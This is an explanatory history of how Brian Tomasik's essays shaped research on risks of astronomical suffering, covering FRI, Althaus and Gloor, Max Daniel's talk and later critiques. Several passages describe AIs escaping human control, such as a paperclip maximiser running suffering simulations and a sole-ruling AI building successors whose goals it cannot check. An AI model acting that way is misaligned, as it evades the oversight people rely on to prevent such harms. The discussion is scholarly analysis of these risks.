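# The influence of Brian Tomasik's essays on research into risks of astronomical suffering

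## What Tomasik argued before there was an s-risk field, 2006 to 2014

Brian Tomasik is an American essayist who has written since the mid-2000s about how to reduce suffering in people, farmed and wild animals, insects and possibly computer programs. From 2011 he argued that if humanity or its machines spread through space, the total amount of suffering would probably rise, perhaps by an enormous factor. Researchers now call such dangers suffering risks, or s-risks. Two small organisations, the Center on Long-Term Risk and the Center for Reducing Suffering, work on them. Tomasik helped start the first in 2013, then called the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), and advises both, according to Essays on Reducing Suffering, the website that holds most of his work.

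The term "s-risk" echoes "existential risk", which Bostrom (2002) used in *Existential Risks* for dangers that would end intelligent life from Earth or, in a phrase that the LessWrong page *Risks of astronomical suffering (s-risks)* quotes, "permanently and drastically curtail" its potential. People often use "existential risk" to mean extinction, but a future in which humanity survives and fills space with misery also fits the original definition. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, define s-risks as risks whose bad outcome would bring severe suffering on an astronomical scale. Many people who work on s-risks hold suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views that give special priority to preventing suffering, but a person needs only some concern for suffering to find s-risks worrying.

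Evidence that Tomasik influenced later researchers can come from a citation, an acknowledgement, a shared workplace, or someone's own account of what changed their mind, and these differ in strength. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* cites Tomasik where it notes that research on s-risks began only recently. This shows that the Center knew his work and counted it as early, but it may have got the argument elsewhere. A shared workplace shows only that ideas could have passed between two people. Resemblance alone is weaker still, since two people who have both read Bostrom and both care about suffering can easily arrive at the same scenario separately. The same tests apply to influences on Tomasik, which are unusually easy to trace because he names the people who supplied the ideas in his essays.

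### The website

Tomasik had been writing philosophical essays since a high-school English class in 2003. In June 2006, aged 19, he wrote to David Pearce, a British philosopher whose online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative* calls for the abolition of suffering in all sentient life. According to Tomasik's account on Essays on Reducing Suffering, Pearce first replied, "how can I encourage you to get a website?" Pearce soon reserved the domain utilitarian-essays.com for him, and Tomasik learned HTML to build the site.

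Until then Tomasik had been an ordinary utilitarian in the style of Peter Singer. He added up happiness and suffering and considered it a moral priority to create new happy beings. During 2006 he came to feel that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of an experience like torture. He names two influences: Pearce's writings, and a friend who believed that no happiness could outweigh extreme suffering. This direct testimony is strong evidence of influence, but it doesn't show that Tomasik followed Pearce's programme, and his site later carried an essay called "Why I Don't Focus on the Hedonistic Imperative". In 2008 he changed the site's title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering", partly because he no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism and partly because almost everyone supports reducing suffering. The site's domain name changed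 to match in 2014.

Tomasik did all this in his spare time. From 2009 to 2013 he worked as a software engineer at Microsoft, on Bing's search results. By 2013 the site drew about 145 unique page views a day, some of them his own. With so few readers, any large effect it had depended on who they were.

### Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering

Tomasik's most important essay on this subject began in December 2011, when Rob Wiblin, now known as a host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, asked for examples of futures that contain a great deal of suffering. Tomasik outlined three on Felicifia, an online forum for utilitarians, and expanded them into a general argument over the next two years.

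Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, begins by doubting that human values will control the future. Bostrom had described a world in which competition favours agents that have no use for fun, leisure or friendship, and had proposed as a remedy a "singleton", a single agent or government strong enough to keep evolution in check. Tomasik points out that the singleton must also not be an AI with a goal that humans would find pointless, must keep its values stable while it modifies itself, and must be designed by people who care about human values and not just their own gain. He is not persuaded by the reply that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover the moral truth and act on it, because he doubts that there is such a truth and because plenty of brilliant people know what farm animals go through and eat meat anyway.

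Even if humans keep control, Tomasik expects suffering from four sources, and for each he asks whether colonisation might also relieve suffering of the same kind.

The first concern is that settlers might spread wild-animal suffering by making other planets habitable or seeding the galaxy with life. Tomasik believes that most wild animals die painfully soon after birth. Pearce had instead imagined "cosmic rescue missions" to help suffering creatures on other worlds. Nobody has found such creatures, and any that exist may be more like bacteria than deer. Environmentalists might also object to interfering with them.

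Tomasik also discusses sentient simulations, meaning models of organisms accurate enough to count as conscious. A civilisation with the energy of whole stars could simulate evolution on millions of imaginary planets to learn what aliens are like, or simulate wars in detail before fighting them. Humans might persuade aliens to run such simulations more kindly, but humans would also tend to simulate minds close to their own, which are the most likely to suffer.

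A large AI might create suffering unintentionally, through "suffering subroutines". It might depend on vast numbers of small learning processes that are useful for some calculation and similar enough to the pain systems in animal brains that they suffer as they work. Whoever profits from these processes would have a reason to keep running them.

The last category covers possibilities nobody has thought of. Here Tomasik discusses the "option value" argument that if humanity survives, it can learn more and stop expanding if expansion turns out to be bad. He replies that this assumes people will do the right thing with what they learn. He expects that most people would use a new source of computing power to run more minds, some of which would suffer terribly.

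Tomasik argues that some AIs that escaped human control would cause more suffering than an AI with humane values, and some would cause less. The standard example of such an AI is a "paperclip maximiser", which turns everything it can reach into paperclips. If it were generally intelligent, it would need science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures, and a huge workforce of robots to run its mines and factories. It might also run subroutines that suffer.

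Leaving aside any bargains between groups, Tomasik estimates a probability of about 70% that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it reduces. In March 2013 he had said about 75%. He doesn't derive the number from a calculation. His main reason seems to be that life on a planet's surface uses a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured far more could run orders of magnitude more minds than biology ever has. So even if every planet within reach held suffering animals and the colonists rescued them all, total suffering would probably still increase unless the new minds hardly suffered.

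The 70% covers only suffering. Tomasik says in a footnote that colonisation would plausibly increase happiness too, and that some people think this makes up for the suffering. When he asked others a loosely worded version of the question, a classical utilitarian gave 99% to the claim that suffering would increase and 1% to the claim that it would exceed happiness. The philosopher Simon Knutsson distinguishes traditional hedonistic utilitarianism, which gives pleasure and pain equal weight, from a "weak negative" version, which counts both but gives pain more weight. Tomasik gives pain far more weight, and wrote in 2012 that it would take thousands of years of happy life to make him accept one minute of burning at the stake. At that exchange rate, a future with far more pleasure than pain could still be bad overall.

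### If aliens would do worse

A pessimist about space colonisation has to consider that aliens may colonise a region if humans don't. Tomasik works through this with made-up numbers, scoring colonisation by aliens at −1, colonisation that follows human values at −0.5, and an empty region of space at 0. Let P be the probability that aliens come if Earth doesn't colonise. The expected score without colonisation by Earth is then −P, so if human values were certain to stay in charge, colonisation by Earth would be the better outcome whenever P is above 0.5.

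They are not certain to stay in charge. Let Q be the probability that they lose control, to a rogue AI or to evolutionary pressure, and score that outcome at −1, the same as aliens. With Q at 0.5, Earth's colonisation scores

(0.5 × −1) + (0.5 × −0.5) = −0.75

and is better only if P is above 0.75. Tomasik finds it hard to be that confident about aliens, given how little anyone knows about why the sky looks empty.

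In general, the threshold for P is (1 + Q)/2. It rises from 0.5, when humans are sure to keep control, to 1, when they are sure to lose it. But the scores matter as much as Q does. With Q at 0.5, the threshold falls to 0.55 if human-valued colonisation is a tenth as bad as the alien kind, and to 0.25 if human values would reduce suffering on balance, with a score of, say, +0.5. Tomasik admits that human-valued colonisation could also be worse than the alien kind, because minds built by humans would be more like the minds whose pain humans recognise.

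Tomasik then relaxes one assumption and supposes that aliens might also lose control to a rogue AI, with the same probability as humans. The threshold would be 0.5 if such an AI caused no suffering, and above 0.95 if it were ten times as bad as ordinary alien colonisation. When rogue AI accounts for most of the harm and is equally likely whoever builds AI, the expected harm depends mostly on whether anyone builds it, and very little on humans being kinder than aliens.

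The later essay *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that if humanity died out, space might still be colonised by aliens, another species from Earth, or an uncontrolled AI that humans had made, and that these outcomes may be worse than human colonisation. Tomasik's P leaves out the AI because he counts an AI of human origin as colonisation from Earth. Anyone who uses his example to ask whether human extinction would be bad needs to include it, which raises the chance that space gets colonised anyway. Tomasik does not treat his result as firm, and he gives calculations of this sort as a main reason for his uncertainty about whether colonisation from Earth would be good or bad.

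### The case for compromise

Despite these beliefs, Tomasik rejects campaigning against space colonisation, for strategic reasons. He argues that somebody will keep developing the technology, and that those who do will end up with most of the power and a strong wish to colonise. People who want to reduce suffering have a very small chance of stopping them outright. They have a much better chance of getting part of what they want if they offer to accept colonisation in exchange for precautions against suffering.

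Tomasik supports this with the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In a single prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, though both would do better if they cooperated. When the same players meet repeatedly, a player who defects risks retaliation. In the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated game, the most successful strategies never defected first. Tomasik concludes that suffering reducers shouldn't defect first either, though they may withdraw cooperation for a time if the other side doesn't reciprocate.

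Tomasik also fears a backlash. Nazi atrocities made eugenics more taboo than it would otherwise have been, and people smear critics of technology by associating them with the Unabomber. Nearly everybody now favours preventing suffering, but a hostile campaign could turn "suffering reducer" into an insult and destroy that goodwill.

Tomasik (2013) gives a worked example of the idea in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*. Deep ecologists want to preserve ecosystems as they are, while animal welfarists want to end the suffering of wild animals even if that means losing their habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of building the first general AI and getting everything it wants. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth 0, so fighting has an expected value of 50 for each side. But the ecologists care more about large animals and diversity than about the number of insects. The welfarists can therefore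 offer to remove the animals the ecologists value least, and each side might then get 60 for certain.

For unequal sides, Tomasik uses John Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over fighting. If the ecologists would win 80% of the time, they get about 88 and the welfarists about 34 on the trade-off curve he assumes, up from the 80 and 20 they could expect from fighting. Tomasik acknowledges that this kind of bargain gives more to the stronger side, and he sees no way around it.

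The figures are invented, and the conclusion does not hold for every kind of agent. Two sides can gain from a deal if they value different resources, for example if one wants planets for their iron and the other wants stars for their energy. The case for a deal is stronger if at least one of them prefers a sure share to a gamble. Tomasik's exception is an agent that prefers the gamble. If a brain twice as large is four times as valuable to the agent, half the matter in the universe is worth only a quarter as much as all of it, so the agent would rather toss a coin for everything than take a guaranteed half. The parties also need some way to enforce the deal. Markets and courts provide one in peaceful societies, but Tomasik concedes that enforcement is much harder in a race for AI, where a winner that faces no opposition has no reason to keep its promises. For a small movement with little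 to trade, the enforcement problem is the most serious gap in the argument.

Little of this started with Tomasik. He credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, with encouraging the discussion of cooperation in the 2011 essay, and says he resisted Shulman's claim before accepting it. He writes that the 2013 essay "draws heavily from the ideas of Carl Shulman". Shulman did not share Tomasik's pessimism, and in December 2012 he wrote a long rebuttal, after which Tomasik raised his estimate of the chance that the future would be good by the standards of people who weigh pleasure and pain more evenly than he does.

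### Suffering in machines

Two of the four sources of suffering depend on the claim that software can suffer, and Tomasik turned to that claim in 2013 and 2014. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013), which Tomasik wrote as a conversation between "Alice" and "Brian", starts from global-workspace theory. On this theory, many unconscious processes in the brain compete for attention, and the winner's message becomes conscious when it is broadcast to the rest of the brain. Brian observes that many other systems work similarly. News editors choose among competing stories and broadcast a few to people who act on them, and a stock exchange sends prices to thousands of trading programs. When Alice asks whether he really means that news reports and stock exchanges are conscious, he says "I don't know", but he wants people to take the possibility seriously because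 a future AI might contain enormous numbers of parts organised this way.

Tomasik also learned from Shulman, in 2009, that such processes might matter morally, and coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" in 2011. Shulman commented on the dialogue that there can be happy subroutines as well, and that he would rather say "sentient subroutines".

Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, makes a narrower case about programs that already existed. Reinforcement learning trains a program by giving it numerical rewards, and the program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. The argument has four steps:

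1. Sentience comes in degrees, depending on how many mental operations relevant to wellbeing a mind performs and how complex they are.
2. Reinforcement-learning programs perform simplified versions of important operations in animal brains. The dopamine system, for example, appears to implement a form of the same learning rule.
3. Those operations bear on how well or badly things go for an agent.
4. So present-day programs deserve a very small but nonzero amount of moral consideration.

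The argument depends most on its first step, that "conscious" is a label people put on certain physical processes, with edges as blurred as those of "table". Tomasik concludes this after rejecting the idea that the mind is something over and above matter. One of his examples is a simple robot with three sensors, which broadcasts to the rest of its program whichever reading departs furthest from its usual level of reward. The robot fits the rough outline of global-workspace theory. Most people would deny that it is sentient, but Tomasik calls it marginally sentient, and far less so than a human. He also argues from evolution that if consciousness switched on at a single point, then two wholly unconscious parents must once have had a conscious child, although the brains of parents and children barely differ. Someone who thinks consciousness is all or nothing can reject the first step, but Tomasik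 replies that they should still give some probability to these programs having experiences that matter.

Even if a program is sentient, it is harder to determine whether it feels good or bad. In *What are suffering subroutines*, a later introduction to the topic on Essays on Reducing Suffering, Tomasik notes that a programmer may be able to add a constant to every reward, making the negative ones positive, without changing the program's behaviour. If so, the sign of the reward can't be what separates pleasure from pain. He compares asking whether a simple learning program is happy or anguished to asking whether a boulder is more of a chair or more of a table. This leaves the moral status of such programs open and weakens any direct inference from more computation to more suffering.

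Others had written about the welfare of machines before Tomasik. His own survey goes back to LaChat's 1986 discussion of whether creating a conscious AI would be acceptable. Most of the earlier writers had advanced future systems in mind, and Tomasik extended the concern to simple programs already in use.

### Dating the essays

Tomasik often revises his pages, so the versions now online are poor evidence of what he thought in 2011. He made major changes to *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* in December 2012, March 2013 and October 2013, and last edited it in July 2019. A bibliographic record of the version dated 9 April 2015 (Tomasik, 2015) preserves an abstract in which "we recommend" a focus on making the future good if it happens. The 2019 summary uses "I" instead of "we" and adds an opening sentence saying that human values might not shape colonisation.

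Other revisions affect the record of which ideas came from whom. In December 2011, the three scenarios were wild animals, simulations and subroutines, and Tomasik credited Shulman with the subroutines. The 2019 text describes subroutines without that credit, but the Center on Long-Term Risk dialogue still includes it. The dialogue dates from December 2013 but was revised later, since it now contains a reply to a 2015 article and a quotation from a 2016 one. The paper on reinforcement learning can be dated more reliably because it was last revised in October 2014.

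The passage on whether human values will survive shows most clearly why the essay's first date can mislead. In it, Tomasik reports a suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld, later a researcher at FRI, that an AI in sole control of Earth might fear competition from aliens and rush to build successors whose goals it could not check. A reader who relied on the first date would place the idea in 2011, two years before FRI existed, and might then credit Tomasik with influencing Oesterheld's work, when Tomasik had taken the idea from Oesterheld.

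## From essays to an institute and a named cause, 2013 to 2017

On 11 July 2013 Tomasik started a Facebook poll to find a name for a new organisation that would study future suffering. The organisation became the Foundational Research Institute. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, the institute was founded that month and registered its web address on 30 August, and Tomasik left Microsoft in October to do research.

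Tomasik writes in a CV on his personal site that he cofounded FRI, wrote essays and papers for it, raised its entire budget for 2015 and hired its first full-time employee. People write CVs to show their work at its best, and he gives no figure for the budget. But the claims are specific, and if they are right, FRI depended on him in 2015 for money and recruitment as well as ideas.

FRI also had ties to GBS Schweiz, a Swiss group active in effective altruism, the movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. A profile on the group's website, *Brian Tomasik*, lists him as FRI's director. In February 2015, GBS Schweiz called him "our researcher" when introducing an interview with him on wild animals. So the two organisations shared at least one person, though the profile doesn't specify who employed him.

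In an early mission statement, which survives as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Our Mission*, FRI commits to "effective, robust and cooperative strategies" for avoiding dystopian futures. The emphasis on cooperation fits Tomasik's argument for compromise, which he had largely taken from Shulman.

In June 2016 the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had just become an adviser to FRI, quoted a passage from his own book on his blog (Häggström 2016). The passage follows a discussion of Bostrom's work on colonising the universe, which Häggström thought took for granted that colonisation would be good. He asks whether colonisation might instead be a catastrophe, and credits two of Tomasik's essays on wild animals with showing one way that could happen. Häggström apparently wrote this before he had any role at FRI, so it is better evidence of Tomasik's influence than a colleague's citation,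 though it covers only the wild-animal argument.

### Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering

In September 2016, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor turned these worries into a named cause with their Center on Long-Term Risk article, *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*. They criticize the term "existential risk" for lumping together extinction and futures full of suffering. If an event added 10²⁵ unhappy individuals to a future with 10³⁵ happy ones, they would call it an s-risk but hardly an existential risk, since the happy would still outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one.

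Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets in all the futures that might follow. A few of these are utopias, others mix vast happiness with serious suffering, and the worst contain suffering on an unprecedented scale. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on a person's "normative exchange rate", meaning how much happiness it takes to make up for a given amount of suffering. If H and S are the expected amounts of future happiness and suffering, and r is the exchange rate, then survival is good in expectation when

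H − rS > 0, or equivalently H/S > r.

If the expected ratio of future happiness to suffering is 100 to 1, someone with an exchange rate of 10 scores the future at 100 − 10 = +90 and should want humanity to survive. Someone with an exchange rate of 1,000 scores the same future at 100 − 1,000 = −900. The two can agree on every fact about the future and still disagree about whether to prevent extinction. The rule compares the human future only with an empty one, so it ignores the aliens or runaway AIs that might fill space if humanity died out.

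Althaus and Gloor think the expected ratio of happiness to suffering is greater than one, and plausibly much greater, if extreme happiness and extreme suffering count equally. This is compatible with Tomasik's 70% probability that colonisation would cause more suffering than it reduces, because his figure leaves out happiness. A future with 100 units of happiness and one of suffering still counts towards his 70% if an uncolonised universe would have contained only half a unit of suffering.

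His figure is also a probability, while theirs is a ratio of averages. They add in a footnote that the median future is less likely to be positive, because a few unlikely scenarios hold most of the expected happiness. For example, suppose there are ten equally likely futures, each with 2 units of suffering. Nine have 1 unit of happiness and the tenth has 1,000. Total happiness is 1,009 and total suffering is 20, a ratio of about 50, although nine of the ten futures contain more suffering than happiness.

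Notable effective altruists had privately told Althaus and Gloor that they expected a ratio of a million to one, which the two think is far too high. They argue that people avoid thinking about horrors and tend to believe what they hope for. They also argue that technology has made life worse for farmed animals, even though most people dislike cruelty, and that nobody knows enough about the distant future to justify such a lopsided forecast. The last point seems to merit the most weight, because the charge of bias can apply to pessimists too, and someone who studies suffering for a living may come to see it everywhere.

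Althaus and Gloor also argue that many individually unlikely routes to vast suffering can add up to a substantial risk. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each, for example, would give about a 26% chance of at least one occurring. But the routes they have in mind are not independent. Most need a powerful AI or a spacefaring civilisation, and many need software that can suffer. If software cannot suffer, all the routes that depend on it are ruled out at once.

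An indifferent AI might accidentally create happy minds as well as suffering ones, a point Shulman had already made about subroutines. Althaus and Gloor concede this but argue that what people value is complex and easy to miss, so accidents are more likely to produce something people would strongly deplore than something they would strongly value. In 2017, Shulman disputed a related asymmetry between pleasure and pain on the forum LessWrong. He thought fine control over a nervous system could produce pleasures so intense that people would trade them against the worst pains at roughly equal rates.

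Althaus and Gloor recommend "worst-case AI safety", which means making the worst failures less likely without having to get everything right. They compare creating a utopia to hitting a bullseye, and think avoiding the worst outcomes could be easier. They also want people who worry about s-risks to cooperate with those who work to prevent extinction.

A month earlier, Gloor (2016) had set out the moral case in *The case for suffering-focused ethics*. He defines suffering-focused ethics as any view that gives primary or particular importance to preventing suffering, and offers four intuitions in its favour. Most such views, he notes, allow that other things matter too, so the term could include people who would never accept Tomasik's exchange rate for burning at the stake. Gloor also wrote about "suffering-focused AI safety" in 2016. The 2017 paper by Gloor and Kaj Sotala, an AI researcher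 at FRI, then focused on superintelligence, which might cause astronomical suffering or help to prevent it.

### Who coined "s-risk"

Althaus and Gloor write in their first footnote that Tomasik "essentially coined the term", citing his essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, whose title contains most of the phrase. In a 2017 LessWrong comment, Althaus described the 2016 article as the one that introduced the term "s-risk". The two statements can both be true if Tomasik supplied the concept and the long phrase, and Althaus and Gloor supplied the abbreviation.

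Others contributed too. In the same footnote, Althaus and Gloor mention Bostrom's phrase "hyper-existential catastrophe", and in another they write that the institute is "particularly indebted" to Shulman and Bostrom. The article shows that they knew Tomasik's work and credited him, at an institute he had helped to found. They do not explain in it how they came to their views, so it does not show that his essays changed their minds.

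The definition is harder to date than the name. The article now defines s-risks as risks of events that cause suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", where "significant" means relative to the suffering one would expect in the future anyway. The page lists its last edit as August 2019, but someone must have changed it later, because it uses a name that the institute adopted only in 2020.

In 2017 FRI's staff instead measured s-risks against past suffering on Earth. *S-risks* (Daniel, 2017) defines an s-risk as a risk of severe suffering across the cosmos, in amounts "vastly exceeding all suffering that has existed on Earth so far". *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach* (Johnson, 2017), a critique from the following month, quotes nearly the same definition, without the word "severe". The relative definition at the top of Daniel's notes is probably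 a later addition, since he said on LessWrong that he had added an opening paragraph for new readers, and he revised another passage in June 2019.

The change in definition affects whether some events count as s-risks. Suppose the future is likely to contain a million times as much suffering as Earth's whole past. An event that added a thousand times Earth's past suffering would be an s-risk under the 2017 definition but might not be under the later one, since it would raise the expected total by only 0.1%.

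### Daniel's talk in Boston

Max Daniel, then FRI's executive director, presented s-risks to a wider audience in June 2017 at a conference for effective altruists in Boston. He began with a story from the television series *Black Mirror* in which a copy of a woman's mind, running on a small device, refuses to manage her owner's home. An operator speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. He does this to make her obey, not out of sadism.

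Daniel then places risks on two scales that he takes from Bostrom. Scope is how many individuals a risk affects, and severity is how bad the outcome is for each of them. A fatal car crash is severe but narrow in scope. Extinction affects all future generations and removes everything of value. An s-risk could affect sentient life across the universe, and would add something terrible as well as removing what is good. Daniel therefore calls s-risks the worst existential risks, but adds that some people would not count every s-risk as existential. If a quarter of the universe were full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, they would say that humanity had reached its potential.

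He warns against concluding that preventing s-risks is the best thing to do just because they are the worst risks. If "worst" refers only to scope and severity, preventing the worst risks is not necessarily the best thing to do, because that also depends on how probable a risk is, whether anyone can reduce it, and how many people are already trying.

Daniel argues that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. They require two technologies, artificial sentience and superintelligent AI, and he thinks there are independent reasons to expect both. He rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager, in which hell is so terrible that even a tiny chance of it should govern one's conduct. Daniel says Pascal had no good grounds for thinking one kind of hell more likely than its rivals, whereas worries about s-risks rest on scientific theories and evidence about the world. This answers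 the charge that the probability is arbitrary, but it does not show that the probability is large. Daniel's comparison with extinction is also open to question, because an s-risk requires all or nearly all the failures that an AI catastrophe does, as well as enormous numbers of sentient victims.

Daniel thinks it very unlikely that anyone would build an AI whose goal was to create suffering. He describes three other routes:

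- **Accident.** The first sentient programs might be unable to communicate in language, and people might make great numbers of them suffer without noticing.
- **Instrumental harm.** A paperclip maximiser might run sentient simulations for research, or sentient "worker" programs that learn from pain.
- **Conflict.** Agents competing for resources might harm one another in ways that cause suffering, even if all of them dislike it.

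In his view, some existing work on AI safety and policy already helps reduce s-risks, and international cooperation might too, by making conflict less likely. Disaster shelters make survival more likely but do little to improve the future that survivors would create. His toy example of a targeted measure is an AI that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. This would hardly reduce the risk of extinction, but it would prevent suffering from lasting longer than that. He knew of no other organisation in effective altruism that focused explicitly on s-risks.

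Much of this resembles Tomasik's essay, but the overlap is uneven:

| Subject | Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* | Daniel's talk |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | May experiment on sentient creatures and run suffering subroutines | May run sentient simulations and worker programs |
| Simulations to learn about aliens | A reason for a rich civilisation to simulate evolution | A reason for a paperclip maximiser to run simulations |
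| Wild animals in space | One of four main sources of suffering | Not discussed |
| Conflict | Mainly a reason to seek compromise | One of three routes to an s-risk |
| Likelihood | About 70% that colonisation increases suffering | Not much below that of extinction from AI |
| People with other priorities | Bargain with them and accept colonisation | Share the work and settle disagreements peacefully |

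The closest match is the paperclip maximiser that simulates minds to learn about aliens. This example is so specific that coincidence is unlikely, but it may not have come directly from Tomasik. Daniel names Bostrom as a source for AI that harms sentient programs, which Bostrom called "mindcrime". The published notes never mention Tomasik, but they refer readers to Althaus and Gloor's article, which does mention him.

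### How readers responded

The notes drew more than a hundred comments on LessWrong. One regular called them the most important thing they had read on the site in a long time, and asked why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks from then on. Others were surprised by this reaction. One pointed to Tomasik's 2011 forum post about dystopian futures, and another to Iain Banks's 2010 novel *Surface Detail*, which features a war over simulated hells. Sotala replied that he could not recall anyone on LessWrong arguing that s-risks were a particularly plausible class of risk. Although the idea had been raised before, the case for treating it as a priority seemed new even to people who had discussed AI risk for years.

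The AI researcher Paul Christiano made the most quantitative objection. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less probable than existential risks, and that the available ways to reduce them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those numbers, an s-risk would have to be more than 1,000 times as bad to deserve priority. Christiano agreed that someone who thought it a million times as bad should focus on s-risks, but he doubted that figure. Gloor wrote that he would put s-risks first only under values that give reducing suffering much more weight than promoting happiness, and that he and Althaus had kept their article "balanced" for this reason.

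When a reader mocked the talk's statement that s-risks are roughly as severe as factory farming, Tomasik pointed out that "severe" referred to how bad things are for each individual, and that the same sentence gave s-risks a larger scope. He knew the talk well enough to defend its wording, but this is weak evidence of who had shaped it.

### Tomasik's view of consciousness, and FRI's

In July 2017, Mike Johnson of the Qualia Research Institute criticized the theory of consciousness behind FRI's work. His institute assumes that a mathematical object can represent any experience exactly. Johnson attributes to FRI the view that consciousness is nothing more than what brains do, and that "conscious" is a vague word like "alive". He bases this mostly on Tomasik's essays, which he calls "hugely influential in the community".

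Several of Johnson's eight objections make the same complaint, that if there is no fact about what counts as suffering, nobody can settle a disagreement about it. Tomasik believes that animals suffer on a huge scale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who also thinks that minds are computations, is confident that animals are not conscious. Johnson argues that if their shared theory can't settle their disagreement about a dog, it won't help with an AI. Daniel had replied to a draft that the concept of a table is vague too, and people talk about tables without trouble. Johnson answers that FRI wants to apply the word "suffering" far from its ordinary uses, where a vague concept no longer works.

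Johnson considers one objection about computation fatal. Under some contrived interpretation, the moving kernels in a shaken bag of popcorn simulate a person being tortured, but under other interpretations they do not. If no interpretation is objectively correct, there is no fact about whether the bag contains suffering, and the same is true of a computer. Tomasik himself had written that there is "no objective meaning" to the computation a physical system performs.

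One reader replied to Johnson's post that the contrived interpretation would have to do nearly all the computing itself. Another suggested a test from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, under which a process contributes no computation if access to it doesn't help anyone solve a problem faster. Tomasik thought the test helpful but noted that researchers had used waves in water to help process inputs, so even falling water might pass it. These replies make the popcorn case less of a problem but leave open which of the remaining computations suffer.

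Tomasik accepted much of that uncertainty. In the same discussion, he illustrated his earlier point about the sign of rewards with two simple agents that never leave a room. One stays because it is cold inside but colder outside, and the other because it is enjoying a party.

Staff at FRI shared only part of Tomasik's view. A researcher there, apparently Sotala, wrote that he had not been "sold on the metaphysics" and that none of his three papers in progress depended on it. A colleague reported that most FRI researchers leaned towards the general position that Johnson was attacking, but were more sceptical of Tomasik's refusal to draw any hard line between minds and other things. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that interviewed Tomasik in October 2016, called this refusal his "brand of panpsychism". Panpsychism is the view that mind is present in everything to some degree.

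Agreement about values was also looser than it might have seemed. One person at FRI wrote that before 2016 the institute had treated a focus on suffering as almost a requirement for staff, but had since dropped that requirement. Another said their focus on suffering came from personal experience of it, and that theory came later. Tomasik similarly said that his priorities came from a visceral feeling about extreme suffering, so he would still put suffering first if consciousness turned out to be a definite property of the world.

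One commenter was surprised that Tomasik credited his current view of consciousness to conversations with Carl Shulman, and asked whether Shulman had written about it. Tomasik replied that he did not want to put words in Shulman's mouth, and that Shulman did not necessarily endorse anything Tomasik wrote.

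## How the Center on Long-Term Risk's priorities changed, 2018 to 2026

FRI took the name Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, according to the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* page. By then its research had already moved far from Tomasik's early essays. Its *Research* page lists 140 outputs from 2009 to 2026, 20 of them from 2014 or earlier. Tomasik wrote at least eight of those 20: a 2009 paper on wild animals and the 2011 essay on space colonisation, both older than FRI, and pieces on compromise, arms races, wishful thinking, education, suffering subroutines and reinforcement learning.

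The page also sorts outputs by subject. Of the 20 early ones, 18 are listed under ethics or the choice of priorities. None are listed under decision theory or "multi-agent systems", the heading for most work on bargaining and conflict. The first multi-agent output is a 2017 piece by Oesterheld on AIs that race to improve themselves. The last ethics output is from 2020. All 15 outputs from 2026 belong to the Center's two current agendas, one on bargaining between AIs and one on the characters that language models take on.

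Machine suffering, a large part of Tomasik's early work, gradually disappeared from the list. In 2015 FRI's open research questions still included which processes count as suffering and whether fundamental physics contains any, but with a priority of only 5 out of 10. A 2017 piece discussed training a neural network to recognise suffering from labelled images. No later title or summary on the page has machine sentience as its main subject.

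The idea that digital minds could suffer survived as an assumption in the Center on Long-Term Risk's work. Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center, writes in its guide to s-risks that digital minds might be able to suffer on some theories of consciousness, though he calls this philosophically controversial. He still lists exploiting such minds for huge computations as one way an s-risk could happen. But the Center now worries mostly about deliberate harm. That worry requires only that a powerful AI could one day create minds that suffer, so it hardly matters whether a simple learning program suffers today.

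### From arms races to bargaining

Cooperation lasted much better as a priority. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) turned from bargains between value systems to rivalry between governments. He thought it fairly likely that governments would end up controlling AI development, because no competent military would leave such a technology in private hands. If whoever built the first general AI could take over the world, countries would have a strong reason to race for it, and they would skimp on safety as they raced. His remedies included better treaties and verification, stronger international institutions, trade, and less nationalism. In the long run, he favoured some form of global governance.

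Tomasik was not very hopeful. He quotes the arms-control scholar Ted Greenwood, who concluded in 1986 that no agreement had ever stopped a technology that the United States wanted and was able to pursue. A friend had also warned him that publicising the danger might start the race sooner, but he thought this risk was small because films had already made powerful AI familiar. The Center on Long-Term Risk's web version of the essay dates from February 2016 and cites Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, so it includes material added after 2013.

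In January 2020, Jesse Clifton, who later became the Center's executive director, set out a research agenda on how to prevent catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020). Clifton shares Tomasik's belief that hostility makes powerful AI more dangerous and that verification can help. The agenda also uses game theory. Tomasik had already asked for more of it in his arms-race essay, and had used Nash's bargaining solution in his essay on compromise.

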